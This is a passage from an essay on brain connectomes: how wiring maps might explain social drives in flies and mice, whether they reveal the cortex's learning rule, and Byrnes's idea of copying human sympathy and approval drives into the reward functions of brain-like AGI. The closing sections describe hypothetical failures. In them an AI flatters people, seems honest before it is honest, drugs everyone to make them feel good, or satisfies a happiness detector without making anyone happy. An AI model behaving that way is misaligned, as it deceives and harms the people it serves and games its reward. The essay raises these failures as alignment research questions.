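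The map also suggests an answer to an older puzzle. Experiments had suggested that a song-sensitive neuron in males, vPN1, excites the P1 neurons, but software now predicts that vPN1 releases GABA, which normally inhibits other neurons. In the map, vPN1 inhibits a male-only cell called mAL, which in turn inhibits P1, so activity in vPN1 would release P1 from inhibition. Berg and colleagues suggest that this arrangement may switch a male between aggression and courtship. Silencing mAL and checking whether vPN1 still affects P1 could test whether vPN1 acts through mAL.

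Berg and colleagues found no obvious sex difference in the smells that reach the mushroom body. They noticed differences in its dopamine signals for reward and punishment, but their analysis was still in preparation. If that analysis confirms the differences, male and female flies have much the same learning machinery but receive different rewards, as Byrnes's theory would predict.

Some sex differences do not appear in the wiring. One cell type fires at a different rate in males and females, yet Berg and colleagues found the same connections in both. More than 1,500 neurons use one or both of the genes that control sexual development in the fly's brain but do not differ in form between the sexes. Some of these results may come from technical errors, but the genes may also change how a cell behaves without changing its connections.

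The study also shows how hard it is to compare connectomes. A statistical test flagged roughly 110,000 connections as different between the sexes, but about 72,000 of them joined neurons that look the same in both. The team examined the 500 cell types that appeared most often in this group and reclassified fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from tracing errors or inconsistent definitions of cell types, so the team left all 72,000 out. Two brains from different species would differ far more, and researchers would have fewer matching cells to guide them. Checking for such false differences among the five mammals in Payne and Marblestone's proposal would probably take a lot of time.

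### Parenting, company and aggression in mice

Researchers have found cells that control several social drives in mice, although they had no map of the surrounding circuits. Berg and colleagues call mapping the full wiring of such a circuit "intractable" in rodents because the brain has so many cells.

Parenting is one of the best-studied cases. Virgin female mice usually care for pups, while virgin males attack them. After mating, males begin to care for pups at about the time their own would be born. In 2014, Zheng Wu and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied cells in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that make the neuropeptide galanin. Killing these cells made mice of both sexes much worse parents. Activating the cells with light made virgin males stop attacking pups and groom them.

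Four years later, Johannes Kohl and colleagues in the same laboratory traced the inputs of the galanin cells with a modified rabies virus, which crosses one synapse backwards. The cells receive signals from many parts of the brain, and which inputs are active depends on the animal's sex and whether it has become a parent. The outputs are more orderly, because different galanin cells send axons to different targets. Activating the axons that reach the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, increased grooming. Activating those that reach the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice cross a barrier more often to get to pups. Activating those that reach the medial amygdala reduced the mice's interest in other adults.

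Dulac's group has since studied the need for company. In 2025, Ding Liu and colleagues reported two groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, one active while a mouse is alone and the other when it is reunited with another mouse. By manipulating these cells, the team showed that the first group makes mice seek company and the second makes them act as if they have had enough. The two groups connect directly to each other and to regions involved in reward. Touch was essential, since mice that could see, hear and smell companions through a divider still behaved afterwards as if they had been alone.

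The critical cells for aggression are in the ventromedial hypothalamus. When Dayu Lin and colleagues activated neurons there in 2011, male mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. In 2014, Hyosang Lee and colleagues narrowed the critical cells down to those with a particular oestrogen receptor. Weak stimulation of these cells tended to make a male mount another mouse, while stronger stimulation made him attack. In 2019, Liching Lo and colleagues found that these cells are connected to more than 30 brain regions, with about 90 per cent of the links running in both directions.

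These experiments show that the cells cause the behaviour, which no connectome could do. They reveal much less about how the brain determines when to activate the cells. Rabies tracing identifies regions that send signals to a group of cells, but it misses some inputs and combines results from many cells. From this, researchers usually cannot tell whether two inputs reach the same cell or how the input cells are connected to one another. A connectome would show both for all three drives at once.

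| Drive | What a mouse connectome could add | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Which inputs reach each group of galanin cells, and whether the groups inhibit one another | How hormones change the cells after mating or birth |
| Need for company | A route from touch to the cells that respond to reunion | How the brain keeps track of the time spent alone |
| Aggression | Which signals from the 30 regions meet on the same cell | Which peptides keep an aggressive state going |

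Researchers could also map a virgin male and a father to find out whether becoming a parent rewires the circuit. If the two maps looked alike, the change would probably be chemical.

No one appears to have mapped a mammal's whole hypothalamus or brainstem at the synapse level yet. The nearest examples come from fish. The unfinished map of the larval zebrafish includes both regions, and could show whether this approach works in a vertebrate before anyone pays to map a mouse brain.

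### Neuropeptides

The hypothalamus uses many neuropeptides, and a map without them could lead researchers to the wrong explanation. In an aggressive male mouse, activity in the ventromedial hypothalamus builds up and persists after the rival has gone. Theorists call this pattern a line attractor because the activity can stay at any point along a line, with each point corresponding to a level of aggressiveness. Neurons that excite one another in a loop could produce this pattern, so someone who found such a loop in a connectome might think it explained the behaviour.

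In 2024, George Mountoufaris and colleagues in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech disabled the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in these cells in adult mice. The mice attacked less, and the line attractor disappeared, although the cells' overall activity fell only slightly. The wiring may still contribute, but the state cannot last without signaling by these peptides. As in the worm, a map would have to show the peptides and their receptors, and researchers would have to measure how long the effects last.

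### Axons from the brainstem

Some of the brain's most important signals for learning and motivation come from a few cells with enormous axons. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such group, the locus coeruleus, where the Allen Institute found the longest mouse neuron yet measured. Its roughly 1,500 neurons occupy 0.13 cubic millimetres and supply the neuromodulator noradrenaline to most of the brain and spinal cord.

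The team traced 132 of these neurons in four mice. Their axons averaged 34 centimetres in total length, and the longest reached 70. At the error rate of Google's best software, a tracing of the average axon would contain about 260 errors. Su and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by labelling the cells so that they stood out from their neighbours. But building a connectome requires tracing every axon in the tissue, including thousands that look much the same.

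Tracing showed that the cells are more specialised than many researchers had assumed. Cells near the top of the locus coeruleus mostly send axons to the front of the brain, while those near the bottom mostly send them to the brainstem and spinal cord. Within its main target, though, an axon spreads over a large volume without obviously selecting particular places. Noradrenaline acts on both neurons and glia, so a list of the axon's synapses would describe only part of its influence.

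Su and colleagues then had mice choose between two water spouts whose chances of giving a reward kept changing. They recorded from 241 of the neurons, and all but one fired more after the cue to choose. The cells near the top that project to the cortex also carried a reward prediction error like the one in temporal-difference learning. The researchers needed recordings to find this signal, though tracing could show where it goes. In The Transmitter's *Brain’s blue spot possesses unexpected structure-function ties*, Jeremiah Cohen, who worked on the study, says he would love to have "a real theory of what these neuromodulators do".

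### From a map to an explanation

The fly researchers went from wiring to explanation in four steps. The need for company is an example of how the same steps might work in a mouse whose connectome has been mapped.

1. **Find the cells.** Fly researchers match the shapes in a connectome to images of neurons they have already studied. In the mouse, they would need to find the isolation and reunion cells in the map. Liu and colleagues identified these by gene activity, which does not show up in ordinary electron microscope images, so the map would need molecular labels or the cells would need a recognisable shape.
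2. **Trace what reaches them.** Researchers would follow inputs back towards the skin, and outputs forward to the dopamine neurons. They would also look for inputs nobody had thought of, since a connectome includes these without extra work.
3. **Propose a computation.** They would suggest a rule that could produce the behaviour and that the wiring could carry out.
4. **Test it by intervention.** They would activate or silence particular connections in living mice and see whether the rule predicts what happens.

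For the third step, suppose the brain keeps a level of social need, N, between 0 and 1. It might change like this:

dN/dt = a(1 − N) − bTN

T is 1 while the mouse is touching a companion and 0 otherwise. N rises towards 1 at a speed set by a when the mouse is alone, and falls towards a/(a + b) when it has company. If the reward is the rate at which N is falling, a reunion is very rewarding at first and then less so as the mouse settles down. This matches how mice behave after isolation, but many other equations would match it too.

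The wiring could rule some of them out. The equation needs a route by which touch lowers N and another by which that fall reaches the reward system. If a complete map contained neither, that would be strong evidence against the proposal. The map would be much less help in finding N itself, because need builds up over hours or days. The brain might store it in the activity of a loop of neurons, in peptide levels or in gene activity, and the map would show only the loop. If researchers blocked the touch signal during a reunion and the mouse stayed as sociable as if it were still alone, that would be good evidence for part of the equation.

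The fourth step needs tools as well as a map. A fly researcher can often test a new idea within weeks by ordering a genetic line that marks the right cells. Mouse experiments are slower, and few tools can select cells by their connections as precisely as a connectome can describe those connections. Payne and Marblestone's initiative could therefore produce hypotheses much faster than laboratories could test them.

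### Drives that depend on ideas

A mouse may recognise company largely by touch, but a person can feel ashamed while alone, thinking about a remark they made a week ago. No innate circuit could specify which neurons store that memory, so a map of innate wiring might not be able to explain the shame.

Byrnes proposes that a Thought Assessor uses a simpler innate signal to learn when shame is due. A map could show where the Thought Assessor's output reaches the innate circuit and what other inputs arrive there, even if nobody could decode the memory behind that output.

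The fly has something similar on a small scale. The mushroom body's output neurons carry signals that reflect what a fly has learned about odours, and some of them connect directly to dopamine neurons. The fly's experience determines which odours matter, but the connection is part of the standard wiring. Otto and colleagues used such a connection to predict which dopamine neurons respond to the absence of an expected shock, without knowing any of the mapped fly's memories.

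This answer works only if researchers can identify the innate signal. Touch is a good candidate for the need for company. For shame or admiration, researchers have guesses at best, and many inputs to the hypothalamus could be relevant. A map might narrow the list to cells that receive both learned signals and simple sensory ones. But if people build their more complicated social feelings mostly from general learning and a few basic rewards, even a full explanation of the innate circuits would leave out much of what makes people kind.

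### How far mice resemble people

Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. Work on voles suggests that a small biological change could cause such a difference. In 2004, Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to give male meadow voles extra vasopressin receptors in part of the forebrain, and the males began to prefer a familiar partner, as the pair-bonding prairie vole does. The treatment changed the receptors in a circuit the animals already had. If evolution often works this way, two species with almost identical wiring could have very different social lives.

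Research on voles also shows the risk of settling on one molecule too early. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor, and the voles still formed pairs. For decades, researchers had thought that prairie voles needed the receptor to do so, partly because drugs that block it interfere with bonding. The drugs may have had other effects, or the voles bred without a working receptor may have compensated as they developed.

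In 2025, John Tadross and colleagues sorted more than 400,000 cells from the human hypothalamus by gene activity and found that most types of neuron have a close match in the mouse, though some, including a type involved in appetite, do not. The two species also often differed in how much of a given receptor their cells make. A mouse map might therefore be a fair guide to which cells exist in a person, but a poorer guide to how those cells respond to chemical signals.

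General principles may apply across more distantly related species than particular circuits do. Li and colleagues point out that the fly's mushroom body is built much like the vertebrate cerebellum, although the ancestors of flies and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago. But social circuits can be arranged very differently even among invertebrates. The male worm's extra neurons mostly belong to circuits near the genitals, whereas the male fly's differences from the female are concentrated in the higher centres of the brain.

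Differences within a species could be easier to interpret than differences between species. Liu and colleagues found that one laboratory strain of mouse reacts much more strongly to isolation than another. The two strains share nearly all their cell types, so researchers could match their maps more easily than those of a mouse and a vole. They could also breed the strains together to see which differences occur with the stronger reaction.

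Drives that only people have cannot be tested in other animals. Researchers could map the hypothalamus in a donated human brain and check whether it contains the circuits they had explained in mice. If they found an unfamiliar circuit, they could propose what it does, but they could not switch its cells on and off in a living person. The electrodes that doctors have used in this region affect many kinds of cell at once. The United States and the European Union have also largely ended invasive research on chimpanzees. An explanation of a specifically human drive would therefore rest mainly on the wiring and chemistry of its circuit, with much less of the experimental checking that corrected researchers' ideas about flies.

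## Do the same maps give away the brain's learning algorithm?

A whole-brain connectome includes the cortex as well as the hypothalamus, so publishing one to help explain social drives also makes it available to people who want to copy the way the brain learns. Byrnes thinks this does little harm. He argues that a map of adult cortex mainly records the connection strengths that result from learning, which engineers would call trained parameters, and gives only indirect information about how the brain learned them.

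He also expects further maps to help only slightly, because neuroscientists already know a lot about the cortex's structure. One of the two claims could be true without the other, since a first map might teach researchers a lot about learning even if later maps add very little.

### One strength, two unknowns

A small artificial network shows why trained strengths are hard to interpret. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) compares several rules that set the connection between two units according to how often they are active. Two of them are:

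Hebbian rule: w = p_ij

Covariance rule: w = p_ij − p_i × p_j

Here w is the strength of the connection, p_i and p_j are the fractions of training patterns in which each unit is active, and p_ij is the fraction in which both are. Suppose each unit is active in 10 per cent of patterns and the connection has a strength of 0.04. The units were then active together in 4 per cent of patterns if the network used the Hebbian rule, or 5 per cent if it used the covariance rule. Someone who sees only the connection cannot tell which rule the network used, because they don't know the patterns it was trained on. If they assume a rule, they can work back towards those patterns. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* (2021) is about that problem.

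Looking at many connections helps identify the learning rule. The covariance rule gives the connection between two such units a strength of −0.01 if they are never active together, while the Hebbian rule never gives a negative strength. When the researchers trained a network on the same 60 patterns using different rules, the final strengths covered quite different ranges. Trained strengths therefore contain traces of the rule. But the researchers knew all 60 patterns, and nobody has a record of everything a laboratory mouse has seen, smelled and done.

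A network's layout is easier to read than how it was trained. An engineer with a file of a language model's parameters can see how many layers it has and how they connect, and can run the model or train it further. The file does not show what text the developers used or how they adjusted the parameters. This matters for the safety argument because AI developers already have powerful training methods and might want only the brain's layout. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) kept the wiring of a fly's visual system fixed, trained one strength for each connection, and compared the result with randomised wiring. This did not require knowing how flies learn. Byrnes's point about trained parameters doesn't rule out borrowing the layout in this way, so he has to rely on his other claim, that neuroscientists already know the cortex's layout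 fairly well.

### Identifying the rule in artificial networks

In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues tested how well measurements of a network identify its learning rule. They ran 1,056 training experiments on networks that recognise images or sounds, using four rules and ten network designs. At intervals during training they recorded simple statistics, such as the average and spread of the connection strengths. They then trained classifiers to identify the rule from these statistics. The best classifier hardly ever confused one rule with another, and it did nearly as well on network designs it had not seen.

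So connection strengths can identify a learning rule, but this test was much easier than the one brain researchers face. The classifier chose among four known rules, after learning from hundreds of networks labelled with the right answer. It also mostly used measurements from many stages of training, whereas a connectome captures only one. Accuracy fell when the classifier learned from one third of the training period and was tested on another. But averaging the strength statistics over the whole period reduced accuracy relatively little, so their order in time is not always essential.

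Small measurement errors also made connection strengths much less useful, while recordings of activity from a few hundred units still worked well. Real brain maps contain many errors. In the largest map of mouse cortex, software found an estimated 89 per cent of the synapses, and researchers have to estimate each one's strength from its size. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that recording activity repeatedly during learning may be a good way to identify the brain's learning rule. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) takes that approach. In simulations, its method could often tell whether a network had learned from explicit errors or from reward by how activity changed between early and late trials.

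A connectome might still hold information about learning that a network doesn't need for its current job. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) analyses simple networks whose units feed back into one another. Some features of the connections affect how such a network will learn next but not what it currently does. A complete map would include these features, which recordings of ordinary behaviour would miss.

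### A test that wiring could settle

Backpropagation, the standard way to train large AI models, makes a specific prediction about wiring. The method works out how much each hidden unit contributed to an error by sending the error backwards through the same connections that carried the signal forwards:

e_hidden = Wᵀ × e_output

W is the table of forward strengths, and Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The full formula also includes how sensitive each unit is. If a hidden unit drives an output with a strength of 0.8, an error of 1 at that output gives the unit a blame of 0.8. Most synapses carry signals in only one direction, so a brain that did this would need a second set of connections whose strengths matched those of the first. Nayebi and colleagues also tested two rules that avoid this requirement. One sends errors back through fixed random connections, and the other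 gradually adjusts the feedback connections.

Researchers could use a map that included both sets of connections to check whether they match. A mismatch would count against exact backpropagation, at least through those connections. A match would be less informative, because the Hebbian rule above also gives the same strength in both directions. Feedback connections often run between distant areas, so a whole-brain map would allow a far more thorough test than a map of a small block. Further mapping might therefore help to answer this question about learning, and Byrnes's view that it would help only slightly seems too confident here.

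### MICrONS

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, was a main funder of Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a project involving more than 150 researchers. According to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*, IARPA's stated interest was "to reverse engineer the algorithms of the brain" for machine learning.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, containing more than 200,000 cells of all kinds and 524 million synapses. The team showed video clips to the mouse on a treadmill and recorded about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex over 14 sessions. They then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, watching the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and imaged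 the slices with five electron microscopes over about six months. By September 2024 people and software had made more than a million corrections to the map, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and many of those axons were still incomplete.

The recordings make MICrONS a harder test for Byrnes than a map alone. In the two-unit example, someone who knew how often the units were active together could tell the two rules apart. Researchers now have that kind of information for tens of thousands of mapped neurons, although the recordings cover only about 20 hours of one mouse's life.

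*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the recordings to study which neurons connect. Neurons that respond to similar things might connect only because they are close together. It therefore compared each neuron's real partners with other neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but formed no synapse with it. The real partners responded more like the neuron itself, both within and between visual areas. At the level of synapses, connection was associated with similarity in the features that neurons respond to, such as shapes or movement, rather than in the part of the scene they respond to. Neurons that received input from the same cell were also more alike than this preference for similar partners alone would predict.

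Pairs with similar responses also tended to have larger synapses, though the reported correlation was only 0.032, where 1 would be perfect. Ding and colleagues consider their results consistent with Hebbian plasticity. But they also trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, and the same wiring pattern emerged without being built in. Removing connections between similar units reduced the network's performance more than removing random ones. The best data available therefore reveal something useful about how trained networks are organised but do little to identify the brain's learning rule, which strongly supports Byrnes's view.

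### Looking for the traces of learning

Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but individual differences get mixed up with the effects of learning. They can also make comparisons within one brain.

In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined pairs of synapses in the rat hippocampus that connect the same axon to the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair have had much the same history of activity on both sides, and they were nearly the same size. This suggests that activity sets a synapse's size quite precisely. The finding narrows the range of possible plasticity rules, but many rules are still consistent with it.

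In a 2025 study, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues labelled hippocampal neurons that were active while mice learned an association, and later mapped some of their connections. The labelled cells showed no strong preference for connecting to one another, which is evidence against a simple version of Hebb's rule, that neurons that fire together wire together. Instead, their axons had more terminals that each contacted several other cells. The researchers could test the rule because they had marked which cells took part in the learning, which an ordinary connectome doesn't record.

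These studies show that wiring can rule out some proposals. None of them recovered a complete learning rule that an engineer could program.

### Whether MICrONS improved AI

*Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an essay in The Transmitter by a former manager of MICrONS, reports that researchers on the programme started 12 companies, which raised $170 million. The manager has every reason to advertise the programme's benefits to AI, but the essay names no AI system that the wiring improved. It predicts that a new institution with at least $1 billion could map decision-making circuits in several species within five years, then use what it learned to build language models that reason better.

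At least some of the commercial value has come from the tools. Princeton's Thomas Macrina, who earned a doctorate during the project, launched Zetta AI, which aligns images and traces neurons for other laboratories. MICrONS researchers also built an AI model of the mouse's visual cortex, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* relates that model to the anatomy of the cortex's cells. But they trained it on recordings of neural activity, to predict what mouse neurons do.

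The main papers appeared only in April 2025, and much of the map still needs proofreading, so it is too early to call the original aim a failure. But Byrnes can fairly say that mapping and recording from a cubic millimetre of cortex has not yet given AI developers an obvious advantage.

### Flourish

Some investors expect the next attempt to do better. In *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain’s ‘Core Algorithm’* (2026), Steven Levy of Wired reports that the company Flourish has $500 million and a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its founders, the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, want to build an AI system that learns continuously and runs on 50 watts or less. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a single AI training chip uses more than 30 times as much.

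Flourish plans to have neuroscientists and AI researchers work side by side. The team is focusing on cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that one of its scientists considers the brain's standard computing unit. AlleyWatch (2026), which covers New York start-ups, describes the company as using connectomics research. Catalio Capital Management, one of Flourish's investors, lists Vogelstein as a co-founder of both Flourish and the Open Connectome Project in *Joshua T. Vogelstein, Ph.D*.

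When Levy visited around the end of March, the company had hired about two dozen researchers, but its electron microscopes had not arrived and the founders had not worked out how to build what they want. Greg Wayne, a Google DeepMind researcher who spends a fifth of his time at Flourish, said he hadn't known whether it could reach its goal but thought the attempt would lead somewhere interesting. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

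The investment shows that well-informed people think studying the cortex could pay off, but they may still think success unlikely, since a 5 per cent chance of a company worth $50 billion would justify the valuation. They are also betting on the team, other laboratory experiments and products that Flourish hopes to sell sooner. If the company finds something, it will be hard to tell how much the wiring data contributed.

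Byrnes's safety argument depends on the learning rule being hard to extract from maps, and Flourish is paying skilled people to try to extract it. If they fail despite good data, his view will look much stronger. Flourish also weakens the case for holding back public mapping projects, because it plans to collect its own data.

### The two uses side by side

| | Social drives | How the cortex learns |
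|---|---|---|
| What the wiring records | Circuits that the genome largely specifies, if Byrnes is right | Connections that one animal's experience has shaped |
| Use of one animal's map for studying others | High, if the circuits are fairly standard | General patterns, but few individual connections |
| Synapse-level maps in mammals so far | No whole hypothalamus or brainstem | About a cubic millimetre each in mouse and human |
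| Important information that is missing | Peptides, receptors and hormones | How synapses change over time, and the signals that change them |
| How to test an explanation | Activate or silence the cells | Watch synapses or activity during learning |

The difference in the second row may be the most important. Bae and colleagues note that a connectome from one fly is usually useful for studying another, because each fly cell type is a small group of neurons that behave alike in every individual. In mouse cortex, a single cell type includes a huge number of neurons that respond to different things, so researchers need recordings from the same animal to interpret its wiring. If the hypothalamus is more like the fly brain in this respect, a single map would reveal much more about drives than about learning.

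The division may not be so neat, for two reasons. First, the mouse cortex map cuts off axons that come from elsewhere, including those that might carry the signals that trigger learning in the cortex. A whole-brain map would show where these signals start and which cells they reach, which is probably the most useful thing it could add for someone studying learning. Second, the chemical labels that Byrnes wants for the hypothalamus would also help with the cortex, where receptors affect how synapses change. Improving a map for his purpose may therefore also make it more useful to people he would rather not help.

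Brain maps still look more useful for studying drives than for studying learning. Researchers studying drives can start from a known behaviour and trace connections to the cells that produce it, while those studying learning have to infer a process from its result.

### Whether tools can stay in one region

Better microscopes and tracing software for mapping the hypothalamus would almost certainly help map the cortex too. A proofreading system built for the mouse cortex map later helped to produce the fly connectome (McGovern Institute, 2025). Bae and colleagues see no fundamental technical barrier to making maps of the same size in other brain regions or species. Davi Bock, whose planned imaging pipeline would serve many laboratories, told The Transmitter that he wants to use his "high-throughput flashlight" across biology.

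Most of the cost and difficulty is in general methods, but a few parts of the work are more specific. Tracing software may need examples of hypothalamic neurons, and antibodies for peptides involved in social behaviour would probably be most useful for studying drives. A funder who wanted to favour Byrnes's aims could pay for these and for the genetic tools researchers need to test what a hypothalamic circuit does.

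Funders have more control over the data. They could fund maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem in several species before any more maps of cortex. This would avoid directly producing new cortical data, but researchers could not trace incoming axons back to their source, including those that carry learned signals into the drive circuits. Alternatively, a team could image a whole brain and trace only the steering regions and the axons that reach them. It would have to keep the cortical images private, because outsiders could run their own tracing software on them.

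Restricting cortical images would prevent other scientists from checking the tracing or using the data for medical research, and staff might leak the images anyway. The benefit also depends on how uniform the cortex is. If one patch is much like another, as Byrnes believes, the public MICrONS data already contain most of what can be learned from local wiring, so there is little left to protect. The long-range connections would then be the part worth withholding, but researchers need them to trace how learned signals reach the hypothalamus.

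Choosing carefully which brain regions to map could therefore delay the discovery of the brain's learning algorithm, perhaps by a few years, if other groups did not map the cortex anyway. It could not stop people from using the same technology to map regions that don't produce drives.

### What would change the answer

Byrnes's premise would be much weaker if someone worked out a plasticity rule from a map of cortex and experiments on living tissue confirmed it. It would also be weaker if developers copied a layout from cortex and the resulting network learned much better than one with the same connections shuffled. His hope that we can learn about drives from maps would be less plausible if maps of two closely related mice showed that their hypothalamic wiring differed as much as their cortical wiring.

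The critics would have less reason to worry if whole mouse connectomes had been public for years, capable teams had studied them, and nobody had found a useful learning rule. A company that found one might well keep it secret, so silence from companies would be poor evidence that none had been found.

Researchers could run a cheaper test now. One team would train artificial networks with undisclosed learning rules, including some new ones, and release only the final connections, with about as many errors as a real connectome contains. Other teams would try to identify the rules or build something that learns equally well. If those teams succeeded, funders would have reason to doubt Byrnes before paying to map a mouse brain. If they failed, the first team could add recordings of activity, then a snapshot of the connections from earlier in training, to find out which extra data revealed the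 rules.

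## Would knowing the human reward system help to align AI?

Even if neuroscientists could explain a human social drive, engineers would still have to turn that explanation into software and show that it made a machine with no body or childhood care about people. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code of a future brain-like AGI, where programmers could put any rule they liked. He expects that an AGI with the wrong rule would be callously indifferent to whether people live or die.

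Brain-like AGI would learn mainly from reward, so its reward function would shape nearly all of its goals. Today's language models first learn to predict human text and only later learn from reward, so it is harder to show that copying a human drive would improve them.

### From a circuit to a reward function

Neuroscientists would first have to find the cells behind a drive and work out what they compute. Engineers would then write a reward function that does a similar computation with whatever inputs the AI has. Finally, they would train the AI in situations where it learns the right lessons from this reward.

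Even if the neuroscience was correct, copying a drive into an AI could give disappointing results, because changing the drive's input can change the behavior it leads to. In the equation for a mouse's need for company, the need falls while the mouse is touching a companion. An AI has no skin, so engineers would have to replace touch with something else, perhaps conversation, and the same equation might then produce an AI that tries to keep people talking for as long as possible.

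In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) says he sees basically no use for loneliness as a drive in alignment. He is more interested in the drives behind compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms, and has proposed a circuit that might produce all three.

### How sympathy might work

The steering subsystem has no direct way to tell which learned pattern in the cortex represents a friend's bad news, yet the news hurts. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, suggests how the brain might solve this problem:

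1. Circuits in the brainstem detect faces, voices and other simple signs of a person. They switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
2. A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts accompany that signal. Later, the mere thought of a friend can switch it on, even if the friend is far away.
3. The signal briefly turns attention away from the sensations of one's own body. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings then settle on whatever fits the friend, such as distress.
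4. Another Thought Assessor has learned to recognise pleasure and displeasure from the person's own feelings, and it now responds to the friend's apparent distress. Because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats this response as information about the friend.
5. The steering subsystem produces a reward or punishment, which depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and on how important the encounter seems.

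Byrnes presents the last step as a diagram, but a simple formula expresses much the same idea:

r = A × F × P

P is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A is arousal, a brief jolt of alertness that is stronger when more is at stake. Suppose P is −0.8 and A is 1. If F is 0.5, the reward is −0.4, and the observer wants their friend's suffering to stop. If F is −0.5, the reward is +0.4, and the observer enjoys their enemy's suffering.

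The learned trigger in step 2 is essential. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Social drives 1* that if only the sight of something bad produced a negative reward, people could avoid it by closing their eyes. But in people, thoughts alone can produce a reward or punishment. Most reinforcement learning systems have nothing similar, so engineers would need a reward function that includes a learned part and responds to the AI's thoughts as well as its actions.

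The same circuit could also make people want approval. It fires especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about the person in front of them. People therefore learn to want others to feel good about them in particular. Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
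|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors, but calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent F. He cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, or freed a trapped rat if they felt friendly towards it. But he admits that something simpler could explain these results, such as an innate liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

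A connectome would make the idea easier to test. Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, following its outputs, and studying each target as a candidate for the "person" signal. A map might also show whether sympathy and approval share a circuit. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he says his hypotheses need much more work and especially need connectomic and other experimental data.

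### How the rewards could misfire

Sympathy Reward makes it unpleasant to notice that a friend is suffering. Helping brings relief, but so does looking away, or deciding that the friend is unimportant, an enemy or doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, and an AI with the same reward could learn to do them too.

An AI that kept paying attention might do something worse, because Sympathy Reward on its own favours making people feel good by any means. Byrnes imagines a superhuman AI strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He thinks Approval Reward keeps people from doing anything like this, because it leads them to respect what others want and take pride in behaving well. Sympathy Reward could be strong enough to override this restraint or too weak to have any effect. Byrnes expects a useful range in between, but does not know where it lies.

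In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) attributes flattery, sugar-coating and fights over credit to Approval Reward, as well as the desire to help. Engineers could choose whose approval an AI wants, but they would have less control over how it tries to win that approval. The AI could get approval without being honest. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how it comes across.

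Byrnes prefers a less direct route, in which pride grows out of something the AI already enjoys. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then becomes proud of being a connoisseur. In the same way, an AI that hated being confused might come to admire clear thinkers and take pride in telling people the truth, even when they don't want to hear it. Byrnes believes something like this happened to him, but he is unsure how it works in the brain. An answer from neuroscience would help engineers, who would need to know whether the effect depends on a mistaken belief that other people share one's enthusiasms, because a very intelligent AI would soon correct that mistake.

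### Building the rewards into brain-like AGI

Engineers would first have to make the AI's ideas about emotions readable by its reward function. They could give the AI emotions of its own and copy the steps above, or they could let it learn about people from videos, then find and label the relevant concepts inside its network. Byrnes leans towards the second method. A detailed model of human emotions would make either method easier, and he thinks a complete human connectome and "a ton of interpretative labor" might make such a model possible.

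Getting the AI to notice people would be easier, because ordinary software can already recognise faces and speech. Videos might be enough to train Sympathy Reward, but training Approval Reward would require the AI to interact with live people who could judge it.

Keeping F positive would prevent the AI from ever enjoying anyone's suffering, but an AI that had never felt spite might misread a spiteful person, because in step 4 the brain recognises other people's feelings by using what it has learned from its own. Byrnes thinks engineers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, unless labelled concepts can serve the same purpose. A description of the circuit would be more useful here than ordinary psychology, because it could show which emotions engineers can remove without breaking something else.

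Engineers would also have to decide whether the Thought Assessors should stop learning. If the Assessors keep learning from an imperfect detector of happiness, the AI may eventually invent a technology that satisfies the detector without making anyone happy. If they stop, the AI's ideas will keep changing until its old reactions are no longer triggered by the right things. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but leans towards continued learning because people already live with that risk.

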